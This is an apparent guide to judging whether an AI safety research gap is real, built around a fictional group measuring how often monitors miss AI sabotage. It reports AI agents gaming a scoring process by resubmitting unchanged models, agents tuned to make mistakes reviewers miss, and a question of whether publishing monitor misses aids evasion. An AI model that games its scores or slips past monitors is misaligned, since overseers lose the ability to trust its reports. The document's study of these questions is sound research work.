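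Model organisms are the hardest area to score, and a single paper was a weak basis for predicting that others would neglect it. Delaney and colleagues noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue even against the company's incentives. Assigning each paper to only one category could also hide relevant work. For example, they used the power-seeking category to discuss an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, but noted that the experiment overlapped with model organisms.

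IAPS did not list control as a neglected area, and one reader asked why, since companies had published nothing on it and seemed to have little incentive to start. Delaney and colleagues had found no reason for companies to avoid control and expected them to adopt it if outsiders showed that it worked. This seems right for at least one company, since Arb Research's 2025 survey lists a control team at Anthropic. In a young field, a reason for companies to avoid the work is stronger evidence that they will neglect it than a lack of published papers.

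### Calls for proposals

Funders can fill a gap that companies leave, but doing so takes time. Applications for UK AISI's Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, according to its *How to apply* page. The UK government announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after applications opened. Research funded by a call that opens today is therefore unlikely to be finished within a year. Projects that are already funded are more serious competition.

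*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. Some of the unsuccessful applicants will find money elsewhere, so the list of awards understates how many people are ready to start work.

The text of a funder's call for proposals is a poorer guide to what others will work on than the grants it awards. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. Almost any alignment project would fit under these questions. UK AISI also says it describes some subfields in more detail mainly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them, so a longer entry does not indicate higher priority.

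Funders may not deliver money they have announced, so it can be a mistake to stay out of an area because a funder seems about to fill the gap. In February 2026 UK AISI said that its next funding round would open in the summer, and in March it still expected this. By August, the institute wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. *Request for Proposals*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), sought projects on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. The call closed in February, and eighteen days later the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

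Some funders look for gaps themselves. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a research training programme, describes how participants work with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. They assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, interview outside experts and pitch neglected work to potential grantees. They also review the literature and draft parts of future funding calls. A gap that several experts mention is therefore likely to reach Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. A founder can ask its staff whether they have already pitched the idea to someone.

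The size and length of a grant help predict when its results will appear. Schmidt Sciences offers grants that can reach $5 million or more for projects lasting one to three years, and its call closed on 17 May (*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*). Most of those projects will finish after Hazel's. The grants in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, may matter more to Hazel, although they provide at most $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service. They support safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Hazel plans to use such models, so a small team with one of these grants could produce the same figure before June.

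Companies sometimes say what research they expect outsiders to do. When OpenAI funded the Alignment Project, it described leading developers as uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models. It wanted independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, including research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working at larger scale, as Business Today reported. Although the statement was partly publicity, it suggests that companies are more likely to compete with projects that need a great deal of computing.

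### Laws that create demand

A law can create demand for a particular result by a particular date. Delaney and colleagues gave the example of the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations of general-purpose AI systems, although standards bodies had not yet defined the details at the time. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, so companies have a reason to study unlearning. Laws that require outside audits also create demand for independent evaluators.

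Companies will probably do much of the work on compliance tests themselves. Delaney and colleagues thought companies might prefer to develop the tests because they could then shape them in their own favour. An outside group that offers another compliance test may therefore be redundant, but one that checks the companies' tests gives regulators something new.

Draft laws are much weaker evidence of future work. China's 2023 draft rules would have required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate" and so created strong demand for research on honesty. Lawmakers dropped the provision from the final text, probably because no current system could comply. A 12-month forecast should give most weight to duties that take effect within that period.

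### Work that AI agents can repeat

Delaney and colleagues expected AI systems to help with much more safety research over time. They thought companies were especially well placed to use these systems because companies have the most advanced models first. Anthropic's recent work fits both expectations. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models could help with scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. In August, Anthropic published a larger study on its blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents only on failures that existing benchmarks can measure.

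They chose ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, four AI agents first compiled a survey of the literature. Five more then worked in parallel, all running on the model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted the code to another model for approval. It then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results, and they repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

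(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They could not use test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it significantly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each method. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours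 the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat.

The study's costs matter more for predicting whether others will do the work than how the agents compared with the researcher. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the training hardware. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Anthropic has also released the software. Anyone who proposes to reduce a familiar failure on public benchmarks should therefore assume that another group could do the same within weeks.

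That group might well choose the same method. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used a single family of techniques. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Similar projects have already appeared within one programme. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), a March study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, presented an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Chen belongs to the same programme, and the August study also covers sycophancy and jailbreaks. A forecaster who saw the March study could reasonably have expected similar projects to follow.

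Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which reached 65% on their safety measure within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the measure covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can replace a company's alignment work.

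The approach depends on a score that people trust. Chen and colleagues had to choose the benchmarks and validate them at length. They point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that failures that appear only over days of work are slow to test for. They did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training. Their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

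Much alignment research has no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) are most concerned about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Examples include deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in use, and combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. They argue that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to notice. Automation could therefore produce many more papers on such questions without covering them much better.

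Hazel's project could be partly automated. Once suitable programming tasks exist, agents could run the monitor on them and count what it misses. Elm, the university group that has studied short tasks, might then extend its work sooner than one would expect from its small staff. Building tasks that take a skilled person more than eight hours, and checking that they resemble real work, would still be slow.

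### A checklist for the next 12 months

1. Write down the exact result, its users and its delivery date, and decide what would count as coverage. For Hazel, that is a miss rate for tasks of more than eight hours, available outside the company that measured it, by June 2027.
2. List everyone who could deliver it by then. Include close neighbours, teams with relevant grants, and one entry for groups that the search did not find.
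3. For each company, ask how the result would affect its reputation, its legal duties and its products. Find out whether anyone there cares about the problem and whether the company has published similar results.
4. Look up grants that funders have already awarded before looking at open calls. Allow for the time between application and result, and give little weight to rounds that a funder has only announced.
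5. List the laws that take effect during the year and the results they require.
6. Ask whether an AI agent could do the work. If a trusted score exists, each attempt takes hours and the software is public, expect someone to produce the result if anyone wants it.
7. Estimate each group's chance of finishing in time and the chance that the users will see its result. Multiply the two to get its chance of covering the problem.
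8. Note what would change the forecast, check it every three months, and keep the old versions to see how accurate they were.

Hazel's founders might give Elm a 30% chance of publishing a figure for long tasks by June. They might think Fir is 90% likely to finish but only 10% likely to publish if it does, which gives a 9% chance of publication. They might also allow a 20% chance that an unknown group publishes. The chance that nobody publishes is then 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.80, or about 51%, assuming that the groups succeed or fail independently. If Elm and an unknown group are both waiting for the same set of programming tasks, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that nobody publishes is higher. Elm is the largest source of uncertainty, which the founders can reduce by asking Elm what it plans next.

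## When several groups should do the same work

Hazel's founders estimate about a 49% chance that somebody else will publish their figure in time. Even if they were certain that somebody would, that wouldn't settle whether they should go ahead. The first group may fail, so a second attempt makes it more likely that somebody solves the problem. The first group may also report a success that isn't real, and replicating its work makes it more likely that people believe the right answer.

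### Parallel attempts

Suppose *n* groups attempt the same problem independently, and each has probability *p* of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Each new group adds less than the one before, because its success matters only when all the others fail.

Groups in one field seldom fail independently. Several of them might build monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and all might assume that this text reflects how the model reached its answer. If the assumption is false, they all fail, however good their work is. If *c* is the probability that it is false, the chance of at least one success becomes

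(1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

The table uses *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and for a real agenda both would be guesses.

| Groups | Chance of success if the assumption is certainly true | Chance of success if it has a 50% risk of being false | Added by the last group in the riskier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 36% | 18% | 8 points |
| 3 | 49% | 24% | 6 points |
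| 4 | 59% | 30% | 5 points |
| 5 | 67% | 34% | 4 points |
| 6 | 74% | 37% | 3 points |

In the riskier case, no number of groups can raise the chance of success above 50%. Suppose five groups are working and a newcomer could either join their line of research or start one that doesn't need the assumption, with a 10% chance of success. The five all fail in 66% of cases, and the new line would succeed in a tenth of those, which adds about 7 percentage points. Joining the five would add about 3.

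This comparison depends heavily on *c*. If the assumption were certainly true, the sixth group would add almost 7 points and the newcomer only about 3, so joining the existing groups would be better. The two options are equal when the assumption has about a 25% chance of being false. A founder who defends a new agenda because it adds diversity should therefore be able to name the assumption the other groups share and explain why it may well be false.

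If the five groups have already tried and failed, their failure is evidence against the assumption. With these numbers, the probability that the assumption is false rises from 50% to 75%, and a sixth group's chance of success falls to about 5%.

The formula also assumes that people can recognise a success. Five groups may each offer a method for making models honest, and one method may work, but the attempts have achieved little if nobody can tell which one it is.

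A common-cause failure occurs when several efforts fail together because they share an assumption, a tool or a supplier. In medicine, for example, a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported in 1954 that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. He had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, and examining another thousand people with the same stain would have made his wrong conclusion look stronger. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for discovering that one such bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the major cause of peptic ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports that two researchers had warned about the stain before Palmer's study, and that he cited their paper.

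AI safety groups have a similar weakness if they all test their methods on one open-weight model or one benchmark, or if two evaluators hire the same contractor. Even groups with different methods can fail together if they depend on the same few donors.

### Repeating a study

Bayes' rule shows how much a repeated study should change people's confidence in a claim. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 50% probability is 1 to 1. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of that result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

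Suppose a positive result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. From even odds, one positive study makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second makes them 16 to 1, or 94%, and a third 64 to 1, or 98%. The third study adds only about 4 percentage points. It may be worth its cost to a company that wants to be 95% sure before it relies on a monitor, but a company that needs only 90% can stop at two.

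Negative results matter just as much. If true claims produce a positive result 80% of the time and false claims 20% of the time, a negative result divides the odds by four, so one positive and one negative study bring the probability back to 50%. A replication is therefore little use if the group would publish it only when it agreed with the original.

The calculation also assumes that the two studies are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the other. Suppose that half of the false positives come from a flaw in a benchmark that both studies use. With the same rates as before, a second positive result would raise the probability from 80% to only about 85%. If every false positive came from the benchmark, agreement between the studies would provide almost no further evidence.

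An independent replication needs its own code and data, and preferably people with no stake in the result. They should choose their method of analysis before they see the results. Rerunning the original code on the original data catches reporting mistakes but misses flaws in the code or the data. If a replication changes everything at once and the results disagree, nobody will know which change was responsible.

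Hazel faces this choice with Elm's software. Borrowing it would save some months, but a bug that made Elm's monitor look too good would affect Hazel's figure as well. Hazel could run both Elm's program and a simple one of its own on a few tasks, and continue with Elm's only if their results match.

Sometimes groups replicate each other without planning to. Two teams did so when they used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal numbers into simpler parts, and found similar features in language models. Deliberate checks seem to be rare, although the evidence is thin. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers: four on training on human feedback, three on safety evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent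 replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that these checks cannot be common.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Navaie classified the papers alone, in a pilot for a study that will cover at least 30 papers and use a second reader. More importantly, a paper cannot cite a replication that appears after it. The result suggests that few claims receive an outside check before publication, but the pilot could have missed every check made afterwards. A better count would start from older papers and search for attempts to replicate them. Only one of the ten papers met the pilot's standard for transparency and disclosure, which suggests one obstacle to replication.

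### How scientists divide their labour

The way science rewards researchers may lead too many of them to use the same method and too few to replicate results. Philosophers and economists have studied whether those rewards spread researchers well across approaches.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-ray crystallography is more likely to succeed, so they all use it. But only model-building would have worked, and they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if some had tried the less promising method.

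Kitcher described each method with a return function, which gives its chance of success when *n* people use it. One version is

*p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p*ᵢ is method *i*'s chance with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed. With *N* workers and method 1 more promising, the best number to put on method 1 is

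*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

Dividing the workers is best whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. This is more likely when the workforce is large, the methods respond quickly to effort, or the methods are similarly promising.

In an invented community of 20 chemists, with *p*₁ = 0.5, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, the chance of success is 43% if all of them use the better method. The best division puts 13 on the better method and 7 on the other, which raises the chance to 51%.

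Kitcher then replaced the high-minded chemists with people who want only to win a prize. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a method becomes less attractive as more people use it. In the invented community, nobody gains by switching once 16 people use the better method and 4 use the other. The community's chance of success is then 50%, almost as high as under the best division, even though nobody was trying to raise it.

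This fortunate result can disappear if a method needs a critical mass of people. One person who switches to it from the popular method then achieves little, so even prize-seekers may all stay with the popular one. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move several people at once. If an AI safety agenda works in the same way, funding a whole team may get it started when spending the same money on separate fellowships would not.

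Under the priority rule in science, credit usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens defended the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way to distribute resources among research programmes for society's benefit. The rule works best where a second success adds little. For example, once one team has found a molecule's structure, society gains little from paying another to find it again.

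That defence assumes the first result is right. Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) cites evidence that many findings may not replicate, and argues that the priority rule systematically discourages people from checking them. In the earlier example, a second positive study raised confidence from 80% to 94%, but a strict priority rule would give it no credit. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020) adds that the rule looks less like a fair or efficient way to divide labour once one considers how news of a discovery spreads. A group whose work reaches few people can be at a disadvantage.

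The scientists in Kitcher's model also know each method's prospects, which real scientists do not. Kitcher defended this assumption as an idealisation of ordinary judgements, such as the feeling that too many people use a method. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models. Weisberg's page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative that treats research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists discover only by exploring. This model seems closer to AI safety, where experts disagree about which agendas have any chance of working. Such disagreement can spread people across several approaches.

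Competition may still crowd too many groups into certain areas of research, as the economists Dasgupta and Maskin argued in 1987. The invented chemists are a mild case, since the prize attracts 16 people to the better method when 13 would be best. Such crowding does more harm if the researchers also share a doubtful assumption.

### Whether groups should share less

Kevin Zollman's work suggests that researchers may also abandon a good approach too early because they hear about one another's results too quickly. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his models and tests how far the findings extend. In the models, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. They prescribe the one they prefer, observe the results and share them with colleagues. If an unlucky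 run makes the new drug look bad, everyone in a well-connected community may stop using it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a community with fewer connections, some doctors don't hear about the bad results and keep trying the drug.

Zollman found that communities with fewer connections learned more slowly but chose the better drug more often. In a 2010 paper he showed that stubborn initial beliefs could have a similar effect. The diversity has to be temporary, because a community that never agrees doesn't get the full benefit of the better drug.

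In Zollman's simulations, the better drug worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the models with success rates of up to 70%, communities of 4 to 100 people, and 1 to 6,000 trials per person in each round. Less communication improved accuracy only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a very small difference between the options. Otherwise it only slowed researchers down. Few researchers work on some AI safety questions, but they can often run a test on a model thousands of times, so most groups probably have little to gain from ignoring one another's results.

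Zollman's historical example was ulcer research, in which Palmer's study supposedly persuaded a whole profession to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Radomski and colleagues used computers to analyse English-language papers from the decade before the study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the idea. They argue that the case therefore doesn't show harm from too much communication, and that other examples may be hard to find.

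Their account also shows how failed replications can mislead. Early in the twentieth century, two researchers blamed particular bacteria for ulcers, and others could not reproduce their findings. The later researchers were right about the bacteria they tested, but a different bacterium turned out to be responsible. In AI safety, too, a failed replication of one monitor is weak evidence against monitoring in general.

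### What racing does to quality

Competition to publish first can affect how carefully people work as well as what they work on. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. Each structure has objective quality scores, including how finely the experimental data resolve its details. Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting its citations from facts researchers would have known before starting.

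Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or about 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Scientists therefore tended to do the poorest work on the proteins they considered most important.

Hill and Stein tested whether work on high-potential proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker in these groups, as one would expect if racing were a cause. Controlling directly for complexity changed the estimates very little.

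For more direct evidence, Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied whether another team was probably working on it. The biologists expected to take 11 months with a likely rival and 17 without one. A likely rival also lowered an index of planned quality checks by 3.4%, and plans to repeat key experiments and run additional ones fell slightly more. The projects were imaginary, however, and the effect on checks was small. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields gave broadly similar results, though nearly 100,000 had received it.

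Later work recovered most of the lost quality, but usually required a new experiment. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving rushed structures. The higher figure counts every repeated structure, whether or not its quality improved. Some of that work might have happened without racing, so the total is much less certain than the finding that people hurry.

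These numbers may not hold for AI safety, but the conditions behind them are easy to check. The conditions are that researchers agree on which projects are important, lose something by coming second, and produce worse work when they hurry. A well-known open problem in interpretability may meet all three, while an obscure theoretical question probably fails the first. Safety researchers may also hurry to finish before a company releases a model, and they would face that deadline even without rivals.

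Coming second is less damaging than many researchers fear. Stein (2021) found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.5% less likely to publish, though they were 18% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal and received 20% fewer citations. Some journals have reduced the penalty further. *eLife*, for example, promises not to penalise a paper because a similar one appeared a few weeks or months earlier. An AI safety funder could also reduce it by agreeing in advance to pay for a careful second study whatever the first one finds.

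Hill and Stein also considered when a race should end. In their model, several teams are useful while nobody knows whether anyone can start the project, because more attempts make a start more likely. Once one team has started, the rest is predictable, so a second team adds nothing. Structural biologists once had a similar custom of leaving a protein to whoever had first grown crystals of it, but it collapsed as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. If outsiders can't judge the finished work, however, a second team may still be useful as a check.

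### A rule for repetition

Before repeating work, a group should list the reasons the existing effort might fail, reach a wrong answer or never get its results to the people who need them. It should then cross out every reason that applies equally to its own work. Repetition is useful only if the remaining reasons are likely and serious enough for the second result to change somebody's decision. Even then, the group should compare it with the other work it could do.

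Cedar's accidental copy of Alder's trial could be worthwhile or wasteful. Because Cedar recruited its own volunteers, its result would show whether Alder had happened to find unusually able ones. That matters if Alder's trial was small and its figure was close to the level at which the company would delay a release, but much less if the trial was large and the figure was far from that level. If Cedar had known about Alder's trial, it could also have chosen different laboratory tasks, so that one badly designed task could not mislead both groups.

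Hazel's main problem with Fir's work is that Fir will probably keep the result private. Hazel plans to publish, so it still needs to do the work that overlaps with Fir's, and repeating Fir's measurement would be useful to other companies. Elm might not finish in time, or its software might contain an error. That error would also affect Hazel's result if Hazel relied on the same software, and a flaw in the programming tasks would affect both groups if they used the same set. Hazel should therefore ask Elm how it plans to build its long tasks, and build its own differently. If Elm publishes first, Hazel's figure can then still serve as a replication.

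## Testing whether an apparent gap is real

Hazel's search found no public figure for how often monitors miss sabotage in tasks longer than eight hours. That alone doesn't make the question a gap, because there may be good reasons why nobody has published a figure. The founders already know of two possible reasons. Gorse started on the same problem but stopped because reading long transcripts cost too much, and Fir is working on it privately. Hazel has to find out whether these reasons, or others, apply to its own project.

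### Why an area may be empty

| Reason | Evidence for it | What it means for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | Experts know of no earlier attempt, and the idea depends on a recent result or on knowledge from another field | Run a small test soon, because others may have the same idea |
| It is too hard at present | Several able researchers name the same obstacle without prompting | Stay out unless you have a way round the obstacle |
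| Someone tried it and dropped it | Old papers or grants have no successors, and former staff remember the project | Ask why they stopped and whether the reason still holds |
| It needs access or money that outsiders lack | Nearly all published work comes from companies or very large projects | Secure the access or money before hiring, or narrow the question |
| It is hard to publish | The useful results are negative, or too practical for journals | Find a funder and a user who do not need papers |
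| It could do harm | Knowledgeable people avoid it and explain the danger in private | Consult several of them first, and agree who may see the results |
| Others do it in private | Job advertisements, system cards or staff hint at the work | Find out whether your intended users can see the results |

Founders may favour the first explanation because it is the most flattering. It is most plausible when the problem is new. Nobody could study monitoring in eight-hour tasks before models could attempt such tasks, so Hazel can infer very little from the lack of older papers. If a problem has been well known for ten years and still appears unstudied, somebody has probably tried it.

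A project's potential harm is hard to detect because people who consider it dangerous may not want to draw attention to it. Suppose ten groups consider the same risky project and each estimates the danger separately. The group that goes ahead will tend to be the one with the lowest estimate, which may be the least accurate. A founder who learns that several well-informed people turned a project down should therefore become less confident that it is safe, even without knowing their reasons.

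Sometimes an area attracts little research because the research is largely done. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes the science of preventing AI-generated sexual images of children as comparatively mature. The area still lacks common standards, adoption by companies, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. A new research group could help develop those safeguards, but another detection method would do little good if companies don't use the ones they have.

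More than one reason can apply to the same area. Hazel may be able to avoid Gorse's problem, because it tells the model to commit sabotage and so knows what the monitor should find. People would need to read only a sample of transcripts to confirm that the model did as it was told. Fir's secrecy is not an obstacle, since Hazel wants to serve other companies. But Hazel needs to ask specialists whether a public list of the sabotage that monitors miss would help someone evade those monitors.

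### The IAPS expert survey

A researcher can ask many experts to rate the whole field instead of investigating one area at a time. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this in *Expert Survey* (May 2025) for IAPS, the institute that had earlier counted companies' safety papers. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, which they drew mainly from a published review and revised after talking to about 15 experts. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to take the survey, and 53 rated at least one area.

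Each respondent chose the broad subjects that matched their expertise, then rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

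The table shows the six highest-ranked areas and five that respondents considered important but harder to advance. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
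| 3 | Tests for deceit, secret plans, persuasion and a model's awareness of its situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Supervising and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 23 | Confidential computing: hardware that protects a model while it runs | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
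| 31 | Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
| 41 | Protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models and their interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 58 | Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 |

Tests and monitoring fill most of the top places, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn is at the bottom. Respondents also placed every area of multi-agent safety in the top 30. Most of the areas they considered important but hard are in security. A low tractability score there means only that respondents doubted $10 million over two years would buy much progress. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. A small group could reasonably conclude that controlling access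 to models matters a great deal but that its own grant would be too small to help much.

### Why the ratings do not identify gaps

O'Brien and colleagues call independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight and multi-agent tests "undercapitalized relative to risk", but they did not ask how much work each area already receives. Their evidence is limited. Of 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of money for top talent was the main obstacle. The report also lists substantial funding for such work. Coefficient Giving had awarded $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks and planned to spend $40 million across 21 research subjects, two of which concerned models that hide dangerous behaviour or only pretend to be aligned.

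The tractability question asked what an additional $10 million would achieve, so it may have captured some effects of crowding. Respondents who thought an area already had all the people it could use should have given it a low score. But nobody knows how many respondents considered existing funding, and two areas with the same promise score could receive very different amounts of work.

Several of the top scores also depend on very few people. All three respondents who rated the importance of predicting new abilities gave it 5. If a fourth had given it 3, the area would have fallen from first place to a tie for fourth. The same extra rating would have lowered the score for finding hidden abilities, which 16 people rated, by only about 0.3 points. The scores for finding hidden abilities and monitoring agents are safer to cite than the top three, because more people rated those areas and their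 ratings were closer together.

Many respondents were probably rating their own research areas, because the researchers recruited mainly by choosing example papers for each area and inviting their first authors, along with some co-authors. Respondents answered anonymously, so nobody can check whether they favoured their own work. Not all of them did, since the three people who rated the study of overparameterised networks, which have more adjustable numbers than their data seem to require, gave it an average importance of only 2. The larger problem is that a different group rated each area, so one area can outrank another because its raters were more generous.

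The ranking is least informative about areas that few people work on. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. Some of these areas may have few specialists, or their specialists may not have replied. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the original list, and the ranking could not include any area that nobody had thought of.

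In their policy advice, O'Brien and colleagues come closer to testing why an area is empty. They distinguish shortages of money, awareness among funders, skilled people and access to advanced models, each of which needs a different remedy. A new grant solves a shortage of money, but if skilled people are scarce, it may only move researchers from one project to another. One respondent also suggested that research in the top-ranked area, predicting new abilities, could do harm by helping people build more capable systems.

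### Other ways to look for gaps

Counting papers avoids asking researchers to judge their own subjects. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 about safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They then searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with the risks of systems in everyday use, including misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, and business liabilities such as copyright violations. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with such risks.

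Strauss and colleagues suggest that the shortage exists because companies have commercial reasons not to publicise harm from their own products, and because outside researchers lack the usage records and incident reports they would need. Access seems to matter, since universities do not sell chatbots and yet publish only slightly more on the subject than companies do. If so, a newcomer would need a data-sharing agreement more urgently than a new method.

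The count does not show how much work happens in private. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to user experience and adversarial tests. The only universities in the sample are ones prominent in AI, so a medical school elsewhere could publish dozens of studies of chatbots' medical advice without changing the result. The paper is good evidence that these eleven institutions publish little on such risks, but weaker evidence that nobody studies those risks.

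*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) combines expert ratings with a count of existing projects. It reports a joint study by RAND, a research institute, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects, and seven others estimated the effort each would need. Two researchers then searched public sources for existing work, leaving out anything too small to make substantial progress.

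The experts gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Confidential computing came fourth. Gekker and colleagues also ranked the projects by cost-effectiveness, lowering a project's score if it needed more effort or if more groups were already working on it. On this ranking, a public hub of security guidance came first with 2.29 and confidential computing scored 0.02, although the experts had rated confidential computing almost five times as important as the hub. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a separate list of open problems, suggests that the main shortage is of people with security experience.

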